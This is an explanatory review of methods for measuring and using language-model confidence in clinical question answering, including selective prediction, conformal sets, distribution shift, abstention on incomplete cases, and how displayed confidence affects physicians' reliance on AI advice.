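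Jais did poorly partly because of a bias toward option C, which it chose on 60% of the Arabic questions although C was right on only 24%. Counting only Latin letters halved that share but left the accuracy and AUROC almost unchanged, so the bias can't be the main cause. The model probably lacked the knowledge to tell the options apart.

### Answering only the confident questions

A system can also answer only when its confidence is high and pass the remaining questions to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction or a reject option. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, cite work on it from as early as 1970, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, brought it to modern networks. For a confidence cut-off $\theta$, the error rate among the answers given is

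$$\text{risk}(\theta) = \frac{\text{number of wrong answers with } c_i \ge \theta}{\text{number of answers with } c_i \ge \theta}$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$. Plotting this error rate against the share of questions answered gives the risk-coverage curve. "Coverage" here means the share answered, which has nothing to do with the coverage of a conformal set. If the confidence scores are useless, the curve is flat at the model's overall error rate. With perfect scores, the error rate stays at zero until the model has given all its right answers.

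Mariya ranked the questions by the gap between the top two options' scores, and measured the error rate at five points on the curve.

| Share answered | Qwen, English | Qwen, Arabic | Jais, English | Jais, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43.9% | 57.0% | 63.1% | 69.2% |
| 80% | 38.6% | 53.7% | 61.5% | 68.3% |
| 60% | 30.8% | 49.3% | 59.0% | 65.8% |
| 40% | 21.7% | 44.3% | 55.1% | 63.4% |
| 20% | 9.8% | 35.4% | 44.8% | 54.3% |

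On the questions where each model is most confident, Qwen's error rate in English falls from 44% to 10%, while Jais is still wrong more than half the time in Arabic. But Jais has the lower ECE after temperature scaling (0.042 against 0.068), so a hospital that compared only calibration errors would wrongly choose Jais.

The curve is based on past questions, and a cut-off chosen from it may do worse on new ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure allows for this by having the user set a maximum error rate and an acceptable chance of exceeding it. The procedure tries a series of cut-offs on labelled cases, calculates the highest true error rate consistent with the errors observed at each, and searches for the lowest cut-off that stays within the limit. For a single cut-off fixed in advance, 59 accepted answers without an error are enough for 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 5%.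 With one error, 93 are needed. Trying several cut-offs requires stronger evidence for each.

With an error limit of 2%, the system answered 85% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, with an error rate of 1.5%. The limit applies to the answers a doctor sees, a guarantee that a 90% conformal set does not provide. Like conformal prediction, this method assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones.

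### A fixed amount of review

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to set the cut-off. A user can fix the share of questions the model answers and minimise its errors, or fix the error rate and have the model answer as many questions as possible.

The first suits a hospital with a fixed amount of staff time. If a doctor can check 100 of the day's 500 answers, the system should send the 100 with the lowest confidence. Calibration is irrelevant because only the ranking matters, whether those answers have a confidence of 30% or 90%. By Mariya's figures, checking the least confident fifth of answers would catch about 30% of Qwen's errors in English and 21% of Jais's errors in Arabic. Checking a random fifth would catch 20%.

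Temperature scaling would barely change which answers the doctor checks, but having the model answer each question several times could change this a lot. Based on Testoni and Calixto's evidence, the repeated answers would be worth the extra computation.

However, ranking by confidence is right only if all errors are equally harmful. Suppose an answer about a vitamin supplement has a 40% chance of being wrong and an answer about a blood thinner has a 10% chance. If the blood thinner error would do 20 times as much harm, the doctor should check that answer first, because 0.1 × 20 is more than 0.4 × 1. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) separates the chance that an answer is wrong from the benefit of checking it, and gives credit for a review only where a rule set in advance would repair the answer. When harms differ, the hospital has to multiply each answer's chance of error by the harm the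 error would do, so calibration matters again.

### When a wrong answer costs 20 times a review

A hospital with enough staff can instead decide case by case whether a review is worth its cost. Take the cost of one review as 1 and the cost of acting on a wrong answer as 20. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, using it unchecked costs $20(1-p)$ on average. Skipping the review is cheaper when

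$$20(1-p) < 1, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > 0.95$$

This is a case of Chow's rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule as answering only when the probability of being correct exceeds $1-c$, where $c$ is the penalty for declining to answer divided by the penalty for an error. If an error were penalized 100 times as heavily as declining, the threshold would be 99%.

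The calculation assumes that a review always corrects a wrong answer. If reviewers catch only half the errors, each review prevents half as much harm, and the threshold falls to 90%.

The rule only requires knowing whether the probability is above 95%, so calibration matters most around that threshold, and a low overall ECE could hide a serious error there. The review *From explainability to clinical actionability* recommends decision-curve analysis, which compares the benefit of using a model at plausible thresholds with that of simple policies such as treating everyone or no one.

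Before scaling, Qwen's confidence was above 99% on 69% of the English questions, but only 66% of those answers were right. Using them unchecked would cause an average loss per answer equivalent to nearly seven reviews. After scaling, none of its answers in the detailed test split had a confidence above 87%, so under the rule a doctor would review every one. Reviewing them all is the better decision because even the most confident group was right only 92% of the time.

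A 95% confidence threshold can leave a lot of work for doctors even when the confidence is reliable. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) tested a system that recommends epilepsy medicines. When its confidence was 95% or more, its precision was 97% in one set of results and 99% in the other. But only 14% and 18% of cases reached that threshold, so the system would still send more than four in five cases to scarce specialists.

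Exam scores rarely show whether a model's confidence is good enough for such decisions, because exams penalize mistakes too lightly. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, tested four open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters on 1,552 questions from Spain's exam for medical residents. A right answer earns three points, a wrong one loses one, and a blank scores zero. By the same formula as the treatment threshold, H/(H + B), answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. Overall, even the least confident tenth of each model's answers was right 30% to 45% of the time, so leaving questions blank never helped, even for the three larger models, whose confidence had an AUROC of about 0.80. If a wrong answer lost 19 points for every point a right answer earned, the threshold would be 95%,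 and the same confidence scores would matter a great deal.

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues also compared Gemma-3-27B with MedGemma-27B, a version with further medical training. MedGemma's ECE was lower by 0.026, but its AUROC was almost the same and its accuracy was 2.3 percentage points lower. The medical training had reduced the model's confidence in right and wrong answers alike. A hospital with a few hundred labelled questions could probably improve calibration more with temperature scaling, without losing accuracy.

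Reviewers who skip confident answers can also miss bad explanations for right answers. When the four models had to justify their choices, between 13% and 38% of their right answers included a clinically unsound reason for rejecting another option. Their confidence was no lower on those answers. Another language model graded the explanations and made some mistakes, and no physician checked its work, so the true rates may be lower.

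### Choosing and combining methods

The table below compares the methods. Selective answering appears separately because it can use the output of any of the others.

| Method | Needs | Output | Promise | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Token probabilities; labelled questions like the new ones | A corrected probability | No guarantee, but usually much better calibration on similar questions | Very little computing; hardly helps to find errors |
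| Repeated answers from one model | Written answers that can vary | Agreement or entropy | No guarantee, but often a better ranking | Typically 5 to 20 runs; misses repeated mistakes |
| Several models | Access to each model | A vote and a measure of disagreement | No guarantee; may expose one model's own mistakes | At least one run per model; misses shared mistakes |
| Conformal prediction | Any score; labelled questions exchangeable with the new ones | A set of answers | The set contains the right answer at the chosen average rate | Large sets when the model is weak |
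| Selective answering with an error limit | Any score; labelled questions like the new ones | An answer or a referral | The error rate among answers given stays below a limit, with a chosen probability | Staff time for the referred questions |

These methods do different jobs and can be used in sequence, so they are not really competitors. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* found, on non-medical questions, that a fitted temperature can improve the sampling of answers for semantic entropy. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) measures how widely a model's answers vary in meaning, then uses conformal prediction to find a cut-off. The same cut-off determines whether the model answers and which responses are included in a set.

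A hospital using a commercial model without token probabilities could combine the methods in four steps:

1. Ask the model each question ten times and record the share of runs that agree on the most common answer.
2. Use graded past cases and Platt scaling to turn that share into a probability of being right.
3. Show the answer without review if the probability is above 95%.
4. Otherwise, give a doctor a conformal set of the likely answers.

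The second and fourth steps should use different past cases. Cases used to fit the score are no longer exchangeable with new ones, so the coverage guarantee doesn't strictly hold if they are reused. Reusing them probably does little harm when only one or two numbers are fitted on hundreds of cases, but Mariya kept the two groups separate, as did Dabah and Tirer.

The fourth step also needs its own threshold, because doctors would see prediction sets only for the harder questions. On those questions, sets calibrated on all cases may contain the correct answer much less often than they do on average. The hospital should therefore calibrate the sets on past cases that the third step would have sent to a doctor, which is a form of Mondrian conformal prediction.

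## Do the signals hold when facts are missing or cases are unfamiliar?

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction both rely on past cases that resemble the new ones, but new patients often differ from past ones. A record may lack the fact that decides the diagnosis. The right answer may not be among the options the system considers. The mix of patients also differs between hospitals and changes over the years. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 32 US primary care clinics in which 13.6% of consultations had missing clinical information, and a study in which nearly 48% of psychiatric emergency cases lacked a sufficient physical examination.

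Suppose a clinic's notes on patients with painful urination leave out their sexual history. A temperature fitted on complete notes might lower a confidence of 94% to 59%, and it would do the same for an incomplete note with the same logits, even if the model were right on only 40% of such notes. Asking the model again may not reveal the problem, because every run uses the same note and can make the same assumption about the missing history. Conformal sets may also miss the right diagnosis more often than the target allows, because incomplete notes are not exchangeable with complete ones.

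If the right diagnosis isn't on the list, the methods fail more completely. With chlamydia removed from the invented example, syphilis has a probability of 0.74, and a temperature of 3 lowers this only to 0.47. Syphilis would be the answer in about seven in ten runs. A conformal set can't contain an answer that isn't on the list, so coverage of these cases is zero whatever the threshold.

### Removing the deciding fact

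*Knowing When to Abstain*, from January 2026, tests the effect of missing facts with a benchmark called MedAbstain. The benchmark has 1,007 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private bank of clinical questions. GPT-4.1-mini listed the key facts in each question, picked the one whose removal would make the question hardest to answer, and rewrote the question without it. The researchers also made versions of both the complete and incomplete questions with an option to abstain. They tested about 20 models and measured uncertainty mainly by the size of conformal sets with a 90% coverage target.

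The table shows the average number of options in the set for four of the models on AMBOSS. These figures are for LAC scores, without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Original question | Abstain option added | Key fact removed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.41 | 2.72 | 3.28 | 4.14 |
| GPT-4o | 3.01 | 3.57 | 3.71 | 4.48 |
| Phi-4 | 3.31 | 4.24 | 3.93 | 5.11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.67 | 5.14 | 4.48 | 5.85 |

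Adding an explicit option to abstain generally enlarged the sets far more than the missing fact did, and the paper concludes that this option is the main driver of uncertainty. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o are exceptions in this setting. For the other models, part of the effect is arithmetic, because a set that already contains every option grows by one when another is added. With step-by-step reasoning, for example, GPT-4o-mini's average set grew from 5.71 to 6.71 options.

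Qwen2.5-14B's increase of 1.47 is too large for that explanation alone. The scoring probably contributed, because the answer key stayed the same and abstentions were marked wrong. Qwen2.5-14B abstained on 14% of the complete questions, so calibration had to loosen the threshold to keep the right answers in the sets. Larger sets therefore don't prove that the option to abstain made the model better at detecting missing information.

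The researchers seem to have set a new threshold for each version of the questions. If so, the results show the effect of a missing fact at a hospital that has already calibrated on incomplete cases. Removing the key fact lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76% to 60%, so a threshold carried over from complete questions would probably have missed more right answers.

The models rarely abstained when they should have. Human annotators reviewed a sample of 49 cases in which Qwen models were given incomplete questions, and judged that abstaining was appropriate in 38. The models abstained in 5 of those 38 and in 2 of the other 11. Larger models did little better. On the incomplete AMBOSS questions, Qwen3-0.6B abstained 36% of the time, the 4B version 14%, the 8B version 11% and the 14B version 31%. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference. However, the prompt stated that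 one option was correct and asked for the models' best effort, which probably discouraged them from abstaining.

### Removing the right answer

In *When Confidence Fails* (August 2026), Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues gave 500 MedMCQA questions to five models. In one experiment, they added increasingly strong warnings that clinical details might be missing. With the strongest warning, average stated confidence fell only from 81% to 80% for GPT-5 and from 91% to 90% for GPT-4o. The models had little reason to become less confident, because no facts had been removed and their accuracy hardly changed. The researchers nevertheless interpret the result as a failure to respond to uncertainty.

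In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which became the only acceptable choice.

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average stated confidence | Wrong with high confidence (80% or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |
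| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |

The figures for the fifth model, Llama-3-8B, are inconsistent, because its rate of confident errors (82.8%) is higher than its total error rate (79.8%).

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o, but its confidence was a better indicator of wrong answers. A doctor who reviewed every answer with a confidence below 80% would see 77% of GPT-5's wrong answers but only 31% of GPT-4o's. The same cut-off would probably flag many of GPT-5's right answers too, since its average confidence on the original questions was only 81%. GPT-4o's token probabilities were no lower than its stated confidence, averaging 0.88 for the chosen option.

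Newer models still have this problem: GPT-6 Sol rarely recognised the unanswerable questions in Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's tests.

### Familiar words in an unfamiliar case

A case can also contain every necessary fact and still mislead a model because it looks like a more common one. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, published in November 2025, tests this with 100 questions written to trigger a familiar but wrong response. One describes a patient who takes a blood thinner and has no brain. Medical texts often mention blood thinners alongside brain bleeds, but this patient can't have a brain bleed. Of the 100 questions, 53 offer the option to seek more information.

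Five physicians averaged 66%. The best of the models tested, all from 2024 or January 2025, scored lower: DeepSeek-R1 got 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50%, and o1 48%. In one answer, o1 recommended measuring blood pressure on the forehead, which is impossible.

The researchers ran each question 15 times and used the agreement among the answers as a confidence score. The four best models were overconfident, and smaller models were even more so. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed, DeepSeek-R1 was right in at least 11 of 15 runs on 45% of the questions and in at most 4 of 15 on 40%. Results were mixed on the other 15%, so a doctor would seldom have seen an even split between right and wrong answers.

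The sampling method may have exaggerated the agreement. The researchers set the generation temperature to zero where they could, and varied the runs by changing the patient's age by up to ten days. Such small changes are unlikely to alter a model's answer. The questions are also deliberately strange, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary patients. The results do show that a model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer even when the case contains the fact that rules it out.

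### Token probabilities from patient records

Patient records are difficult in a different way, because much of the evidence is numerical. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) used records from 660 patients at a large American medical centre. Physicians had reviewed the charts for sepsis, arrhythmia and heart failure. The researchers turned each patient's vital signs and laboratory results into text and asked Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B whether the patient had each condition. They took the token probability of "yes" as the probability of disease, and separately asked the models for a percentage.

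Neither the token probability nor the stated percentage helped to identify the patients who had the disease. Their average AUROCs were 0.499 and 0.509. The token probabilities always fell between 0.323 and 0.337, so a doctor would have seen about 33% for every patient and every disease.

The calibration error could easily have hidden this. For sepsis, the ECE of the token probabilities was only 0.07 for both models, because 43% of the patients had sepsis and 33% is not far from that. For heart failure, which 11% had, the ECE rose to 0.21 for Mistral and 0.25 for Llama. It rose because the nearly constant probability was further from the share of patients with the disease, not because the models' answers had become less informative.

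XGBoost, a conventional method that combines many decision trees, did better with the same measurements, so the records did contain useful information. It did nearly as well on sepsis when Gao and colleagues trained it on the language models' embeddings of the records instead. The models' internal states therefore carried information about sepsis that the probability of the answer letter didn't reflect. Both language models are old, and newer ones may handle numbers better, but good results on exam questions can't replace a test on a hospital's own records.

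### When the mix of patients changes

A change in the mix of patients can break a guarantee even if the model does equally well on each kind of case. Suppose conformal sets contain the right diagnosis in 95% of simple cases and 70% of complex ones. A hospital where 80% of cases are simple gets an overall coverage of 90%. At a referral centre where only 20% are simple, the same threshold gives

$$0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.70 = 0.75$$

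A change in how common a disease is affects probabilities in a similar way. If patients with and without the disease look the same as before, the correct odds for each patient change by a constant factor:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the old share of patients with the disease and $\pi'$ is the new one. In *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026), researchers trained models on volunteers with mild memory problems who had joined a study in 2004 and 2005, 50.6% of whom went on to develop Alzheimer's disease. They then applied the models to people who joined between 2010 and 2021, 17.8% of whom developed it. By the formula, a risk of 70% in the first group corresponds to 33% in the second. Platt scaling can make that correction, with a shift of about −1.55, but temperature scaling can't.

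The models still ranked the later patients well, with an AUROC of about 0.87, but the study found that their probabilities needed recalibration. The study describes the models as overconfident because their calibration slope was 2.06. However, a slope above 1 usually means that the probabilities should be spread further apart, which suggests underconfidence. The need for recalibration is therefore clearer than whether the models were overconfident or underconfident.

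Moving a model to another hospital can do much more damage. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), conventional models that predict chronic kidney disease had a coverage target of 90% but reached only 22% to 25% on hospital patients from the MIMIC database. The size of the prediction sets did not reveal this failure. One model returned a single answer for every patient, which would normally suggest high confidence, but about three-quarters of those answers were wrong.

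### Giving similar cases more weight

Weighted conformal prediction tries to correct for a changed mix of patients without any confirmed diagnoses from the new hospital. Each calibration case gets a weight $r(x_i)$, which is how common such cases are at the new hospital divided by how common they are in the calibration data. The threshold for a new case $x$ is then

$$\hat q(x) = \min\Bigl\{s : \frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i\le s} r(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x_i) + r(x)} \ge 1-\alpha\Bigr\}$$

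If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal threshold.

In the multiple-choice example, nine calibration scores and an error rate of 20% gave a threshold of 0.58. Suppose the three highest scores, 0.41, 0.58 and 0.83, came from elderly patients, who make up a third of the calibration cases but two-thirds of patients at the new hospital. Each elderly patient then gets a weight of 2 and each younger one a weight of 0.5. The nine weights add up to 9, and a new elderly patient's weight brings the total to 11. The scores up to 0.58 have a combined weight of 7, or 64% of the total, which is short of the required 80%. Including 0.83 brings the share to 82%, so the threshold rises to 0.83. Any option with a probability of at least 0.17 now enters the set, compared with 0.42 before.

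The method assumes that the same description has the same chance of each diagnosis in both places. A note about fever and chills may suggest influenza in one country and malaria in another, and weighting notes by their content cannot correct for that. Weighting also needs some overlap between old and new cases. If all the calibration notes are complete, the method has no incomplete notes to weight more heavily.

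With text, it is also hard to measure how common a particular case history is. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) converts each question into an embedding and trains a classifier to tell calibration questions from new ones. Calibration questions that the classifier cannot easily separate from the new ones get more weight. To avoid extreme results, the method replaces the new question's own weight with the largest weight among the calibration questions. Its guarantee is only approximate. Coverage can fall short by an amount that depends on how much the scores differ between the two groups, and nobody can calculate that amount without the right answers.

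Lin and colleagues tested 16 older open-weight models on exam questions from MMLU, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Every model had pairs where ordinary conformal coverage was well below the 90% target. For several models, this happened on about half the pairs or more, and median coverage was below 90%. Weighting helped most where ordinary coverage was worst, and it raised every model's median coverage while making the prediction sets modestly larger.

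Researchers have also tried weighting on clinical data, though with survival models instead of language models. In *Weighted Conformal Prediction for Survival Analysis under Covariate Shift* (2025), the intervals contained 93.3% of the observed survival times in a breast cancer dataset. That figure leaves out patients whose survival time was unknown, for example because the study ended first.

### Recalibrating on local patients

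A hospital that can confirm some diagnoses can set the threshold or fit Platt scaling on its own cases, so it doesn't need to estimate weights. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) tested this with models that predict death from sepsis using gene activity. Coverage varied widely across four groups of patients that the models had not seen. When the researchers calibrated on patients from the same group without changing the models, coverage returned to near the 90% target, so the old threshold was the main problem.

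Local calibration can also make predictions more useful where coverage is already adequate. *A Multi-Cohort Validation of Censoring-Aware Conformal Lower Predictive Bounds* (2026) concerns models that use pathology data to predict a cancer patient's minimum survival time. At new sites, estimated coverage was above 95% with both the original and local calibration. But for one group of lung cancer patients, local calibration raised the typical predicted minimum from 54 days to 120.

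A hospital also has to decide which patients to calibrate together. In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) studied missing measurements and changes of hospital together. They used 106,488 intensive care records from 82 American hospitals to predict death in hospital. They set one threshold for patients with a particular measurement on record and another for patients without it. With logistic regression and patients pooled from all the test hospitals, this reduced the worse group's average distance from the 90% coverage target from 4.0 to 2.1 percentage points.

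Within individual hospitals, the improvement shrank to about 0.5 points. With XGBoost, results got slightly worse, though chance could explain that. Pooling hides errors that cancel out. If coverage is 95% at one hospital and 85% at another of the same size, the pooled figure is 90%. A company that reports good pooled coverage across many hospitals has therefore not shown that its system works at any particular one.

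You and colleagues also found that XGBoost's prediction sets covered 89.5% of all patients but only 16.1% of those who died. Calibrating by both predicted risk and outcome raised coverage of the deaths to 90.8%, but 63.7% of patients then got a set containing both survival and death, which doesn't help a doctor predict the outcome.

### Watching coverage over time

Local calibration also becomes outdated, so a hospital needs to keep checking it. The kidney disease study recommends tracking conformal coverage as a warning sign. Coverage in that study fell from 97% on the original data to 22% on the new patients, a drop that would have been obvious after a few dozen confirmed diagnoses.

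Smaller drops in coverage take longer to detect. Suppose a hospital checks confirmed cases in batches of 100 and investigates if the prediction sets miss the correct answer in 16 or more. If coverage is still 90%, chance alone will trigger an investigation about 4% of the time. If coverage has fallen to 80%, a batch will trigger one about 87% of the time. A fall to 87% coverage would usually go unnoticed in a single batch.

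The confirmed cases may also be unrepresentative. Doctors order more tests for some patients than for others, and a patient who was wrongly reassured may never return. Coverage among confirmed cases could then be higher than coverage among all patients. A classifier like the one Lin and colleagues use could give an earlier warning, since it needs no diagnoses. If it can easily distinguish this month's notes from the calibration notes, the notes have changed, though the change may not affect the model's accuracy.

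### Training a model to recognise insufficient evidence

None of these corrections shows a doctor that a particular note lacks a necessary fact. Zhou and colleagues built ConfiDx to do this by fine-tuning four open-weight models with 70 billion parameters on 17,057 hospital notes from MIMIC. They collected official diagnostic criteria for each disease, marked the evidence for them in the notes, and hid some of that evidence in half of the notes. They trained the models to output a diagnosis and an explanation, and to indicate whether the evidence was sufficient and what was missing.

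DeepSeek-R1-70B, the best model before this training, scored 0.057 at recognising insufficient evidence before it and 0.658 after. This score probably covers only the notes with hidden evidence, because random guessing would get about half of all the notes right. The four trained models averaged 0.471 on diseases absent from the training data and 0.497 on notes from a second hospital system. Both averages are far better than the untrained models' scores, but the trained models would still miss many incomplete notes in the settings where a hospital most needs a warning.

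Commercial models did better than the untrained open ones, at least when given the right diagnosis and its criteria. Zhou and colleagues gave them this information with published case reports and asked only whether the evidence was sufficient. OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.0 were right 45% of the time and the full version of DeepSeek-R1 65%, while the ConfiDx models scored between 80% and 90%. There were only 20 reports, so each one changes a score by five percentage points, and the commercial models date from early 2025 or before.

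In a separate test on 200 notes, medical experts working alone did better than ConfiDx at every task. With its help, their recognition of insufficient evidence improved by 10.7%. The experts gave the model their own diagnosis first, so this result doesn't show how well ConfiDx would work if they saw its output first.

ConfiDx is the only one of these remedies that its developers tested with language models on real clinical notes. But they created the gaps in those notes by hiding evidence that doctors had already recorded. In practice, a doctor may skip a test because the patient looks well or is too ill to wait for it. The missing result can then be a clue to the diagnosis, and training on artificial gaps cannot teach a model to use that clue.

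## Does a displayed confidence score change clinicians' reliance for the better?

Even a well-calibrated confidence score helps patients only if it leads clinicians to make better decisions. Ideally, a low score would make clinicians doubt wrong advice, and a high one would make them reconsider their own mistakes. Researchers call this appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how to measure it, cites a definition that requires people to be able to tell right advice from wrong and to act on the difference. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance.

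### Adopting right advice and resisting wrong advice

To measure reliance, researchers have clinicians answer a question alone, show them the AI's advice, and let them answer again. Two rates then describe how the clinicians used the advice:

$$\text{adoption rate} = \frac{\text{cases where the clinician switched to the right answer}}{\text{cases where the clinician was wrong and the advice right}}$$

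$$\text{resistance rate} = \frac{\text{cases where the clinician kept the right answer}}{\text{cases where the clinician was right and the advice wrong}}$$

These two rates are usually called relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. A clinician who used the advice perfectly would score 100% on both. The rates exclude cases where the clinician and the AI were both right or both wrong, because following the advice in those cases could not correct or cause a mistake.

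In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions before and after seeing a language-model assistant's answer and sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and they adopted right advice in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%). But when their first answer was right and the assistant's was wrong, they kept their own in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%) and gave it up in the other 17.

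Clinicians' average accuracy can rise even as they become less likely to resist wrong advice. In the invented example below, clinicians make 1,000 decisions and get 700 right before seeing the AI's advice. The AI is right in 200 of the 300 cases they get wrong, and wrong in 50 of the 700 they get right.

| | Advice alone | Advice with a confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | 50% (100 of 200) | 70% (140 of 200) |
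| Resistance rate | 80% (40 of 50) | 50% (25 of 50) |
| Right answers lost | 10 | 25 |
| Final accuracy | 79.0% | 81.5% |

Displaying the score raises clinicians' accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, but they abandon correct answers two and a half times as often as they do without it. The AI corrects clinicians in many more cases than it could mislead them, so anything that makes them follow it more often raises average accuracy, even if they are no better at spotting its errors. Patients may be worse off overall if the abandoned answers include a cancer that the doctor had found unaided.

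A study that reports only average accuracy therefore can't show whether a confidence score improved reliance. Ideally, a study would report both rates with and without the score.

### Trust is a different thing

Many studies ask clinicians how much they trust a system instead of measuring how much they rely on it. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as the behaviour that follows from it. Among the 223 dermatologists studied, those who trusted the AI more had a higher adoption rate but a lower resistance rate, so more trust is not in itself an improvement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, also warns that clinicians' reliance can change independently of the confidence they report.

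Clinicians' trust in a classifier can rise without a clear gain in their accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested an image classifier, not a language model, with 116 clinicians. The clinicians first saw only its diagnosis, melanoma or harmless mole. In a later phase they also saw an explanation and how certain the classifier was. Their trust rose by 17.5%, but their accuracy rose only from 72.3% to 73.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

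The displayed certainty had little effect. In the later phase, when clinicians could see the classifier's certainty, their average trust was 6.95 for confident classifications and 6.96 for uncertain ones. Their confidence in their own diagnoses was slightly higher when the classifier was confident (7.82 against 7.69). Part of that gap was probably due to the images themselves, because there was a gap of 0.07 before the certainty was displayed, though that earlier gap was small enough to be chance.

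Agreement with the classifier's wrong diagnoses rose from 63.0% to 67.9%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from −1.2 to 10.9 points, so the display may have had no effect or may have clearly worsened overreliance. The explanations and the certainty appeared together, so the study can't separate their effects on agreement.

### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

Training doctors in the use of AI doesn't remove the danger of wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the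 recommendations on three of the cases.

Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from graded the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' leading diagnosis was also less accurate with flawed advice, by 18.3 points after adjustment.

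The loss in the affected cases was probably greater than 14 points. If the errors affected only the three flawed cases, an average loss of 14 points over all six cases means a loss of about 28 points on those three. Also, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

However, the trial doesn't show how often physicians resisted wrong advice. Some physicians would have reached the right diagnosis alone and were misled by the flawed advice. Others would have been wrong anyway and only missed the help that correct advice gave the other group. Both effects lower the flawed-advice group's score relative to the other group's, but only the first is a failure to resist wrong advice. A third group working without ChatGPT would have helped to separate the two.

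### A benchmark figure and a traffic light

The same research group then tested a remedy. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time both groups received planted errors, in three of the six cases. The control group saw the recommendations alone. The treatment group also saw two cues, which the researchers call a nudge:

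- ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks, to set expectations.
- A numerical rating of the recommendation for the case at hand, with a traffic light.

The rating came from a small ensemble. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the mean determined the colour. The trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva gives the rules:

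| Colour | Mean rating of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy |
| Orange | Above the benchmark accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 90%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% average 85%, so the light is red. Ratings of 100%, 95% and 90% average 95%, so it is orange. The light is green only if all three ratings are 100%, and the registration specifies that a standard safety warning stays on the screen even then.

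The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most direct evidence that a displayed confidence signal can help physicians who use a language model, but the true effect could be anywhere from barely noticeable to large.

The score is again a composite, covering the list of possible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The registration lists the accuracy of the leading diagnosis as a secondary outcome and includes a planned comparison of the effect across the colours of the light. The abstract by Qazi and colleagues reports neither. It also does not report results separately for cases with correct and wrong advice, and several patterns of results could produce the same average, as this invented table shows.

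| Change in score where the advice was wrong | Change where it was right | Average |
|---|---|---|
| +15.2 points | 0 | +7.6 |
| +7.6 points | +7.6 points | +7.6 |
| +20.0 points | −4.8 points | +7.6 |

The last row would mean that the warnings made physicians more sceptical of good advice as well as bad. That might still be worthwhile in this trial, where half of the recommendations were wrong, but if only 10% were wrong, the same changes would lower the average score by about 2.3 points. The researchers have promised to release the participants' data on publication, which should allow others to calculate the split.

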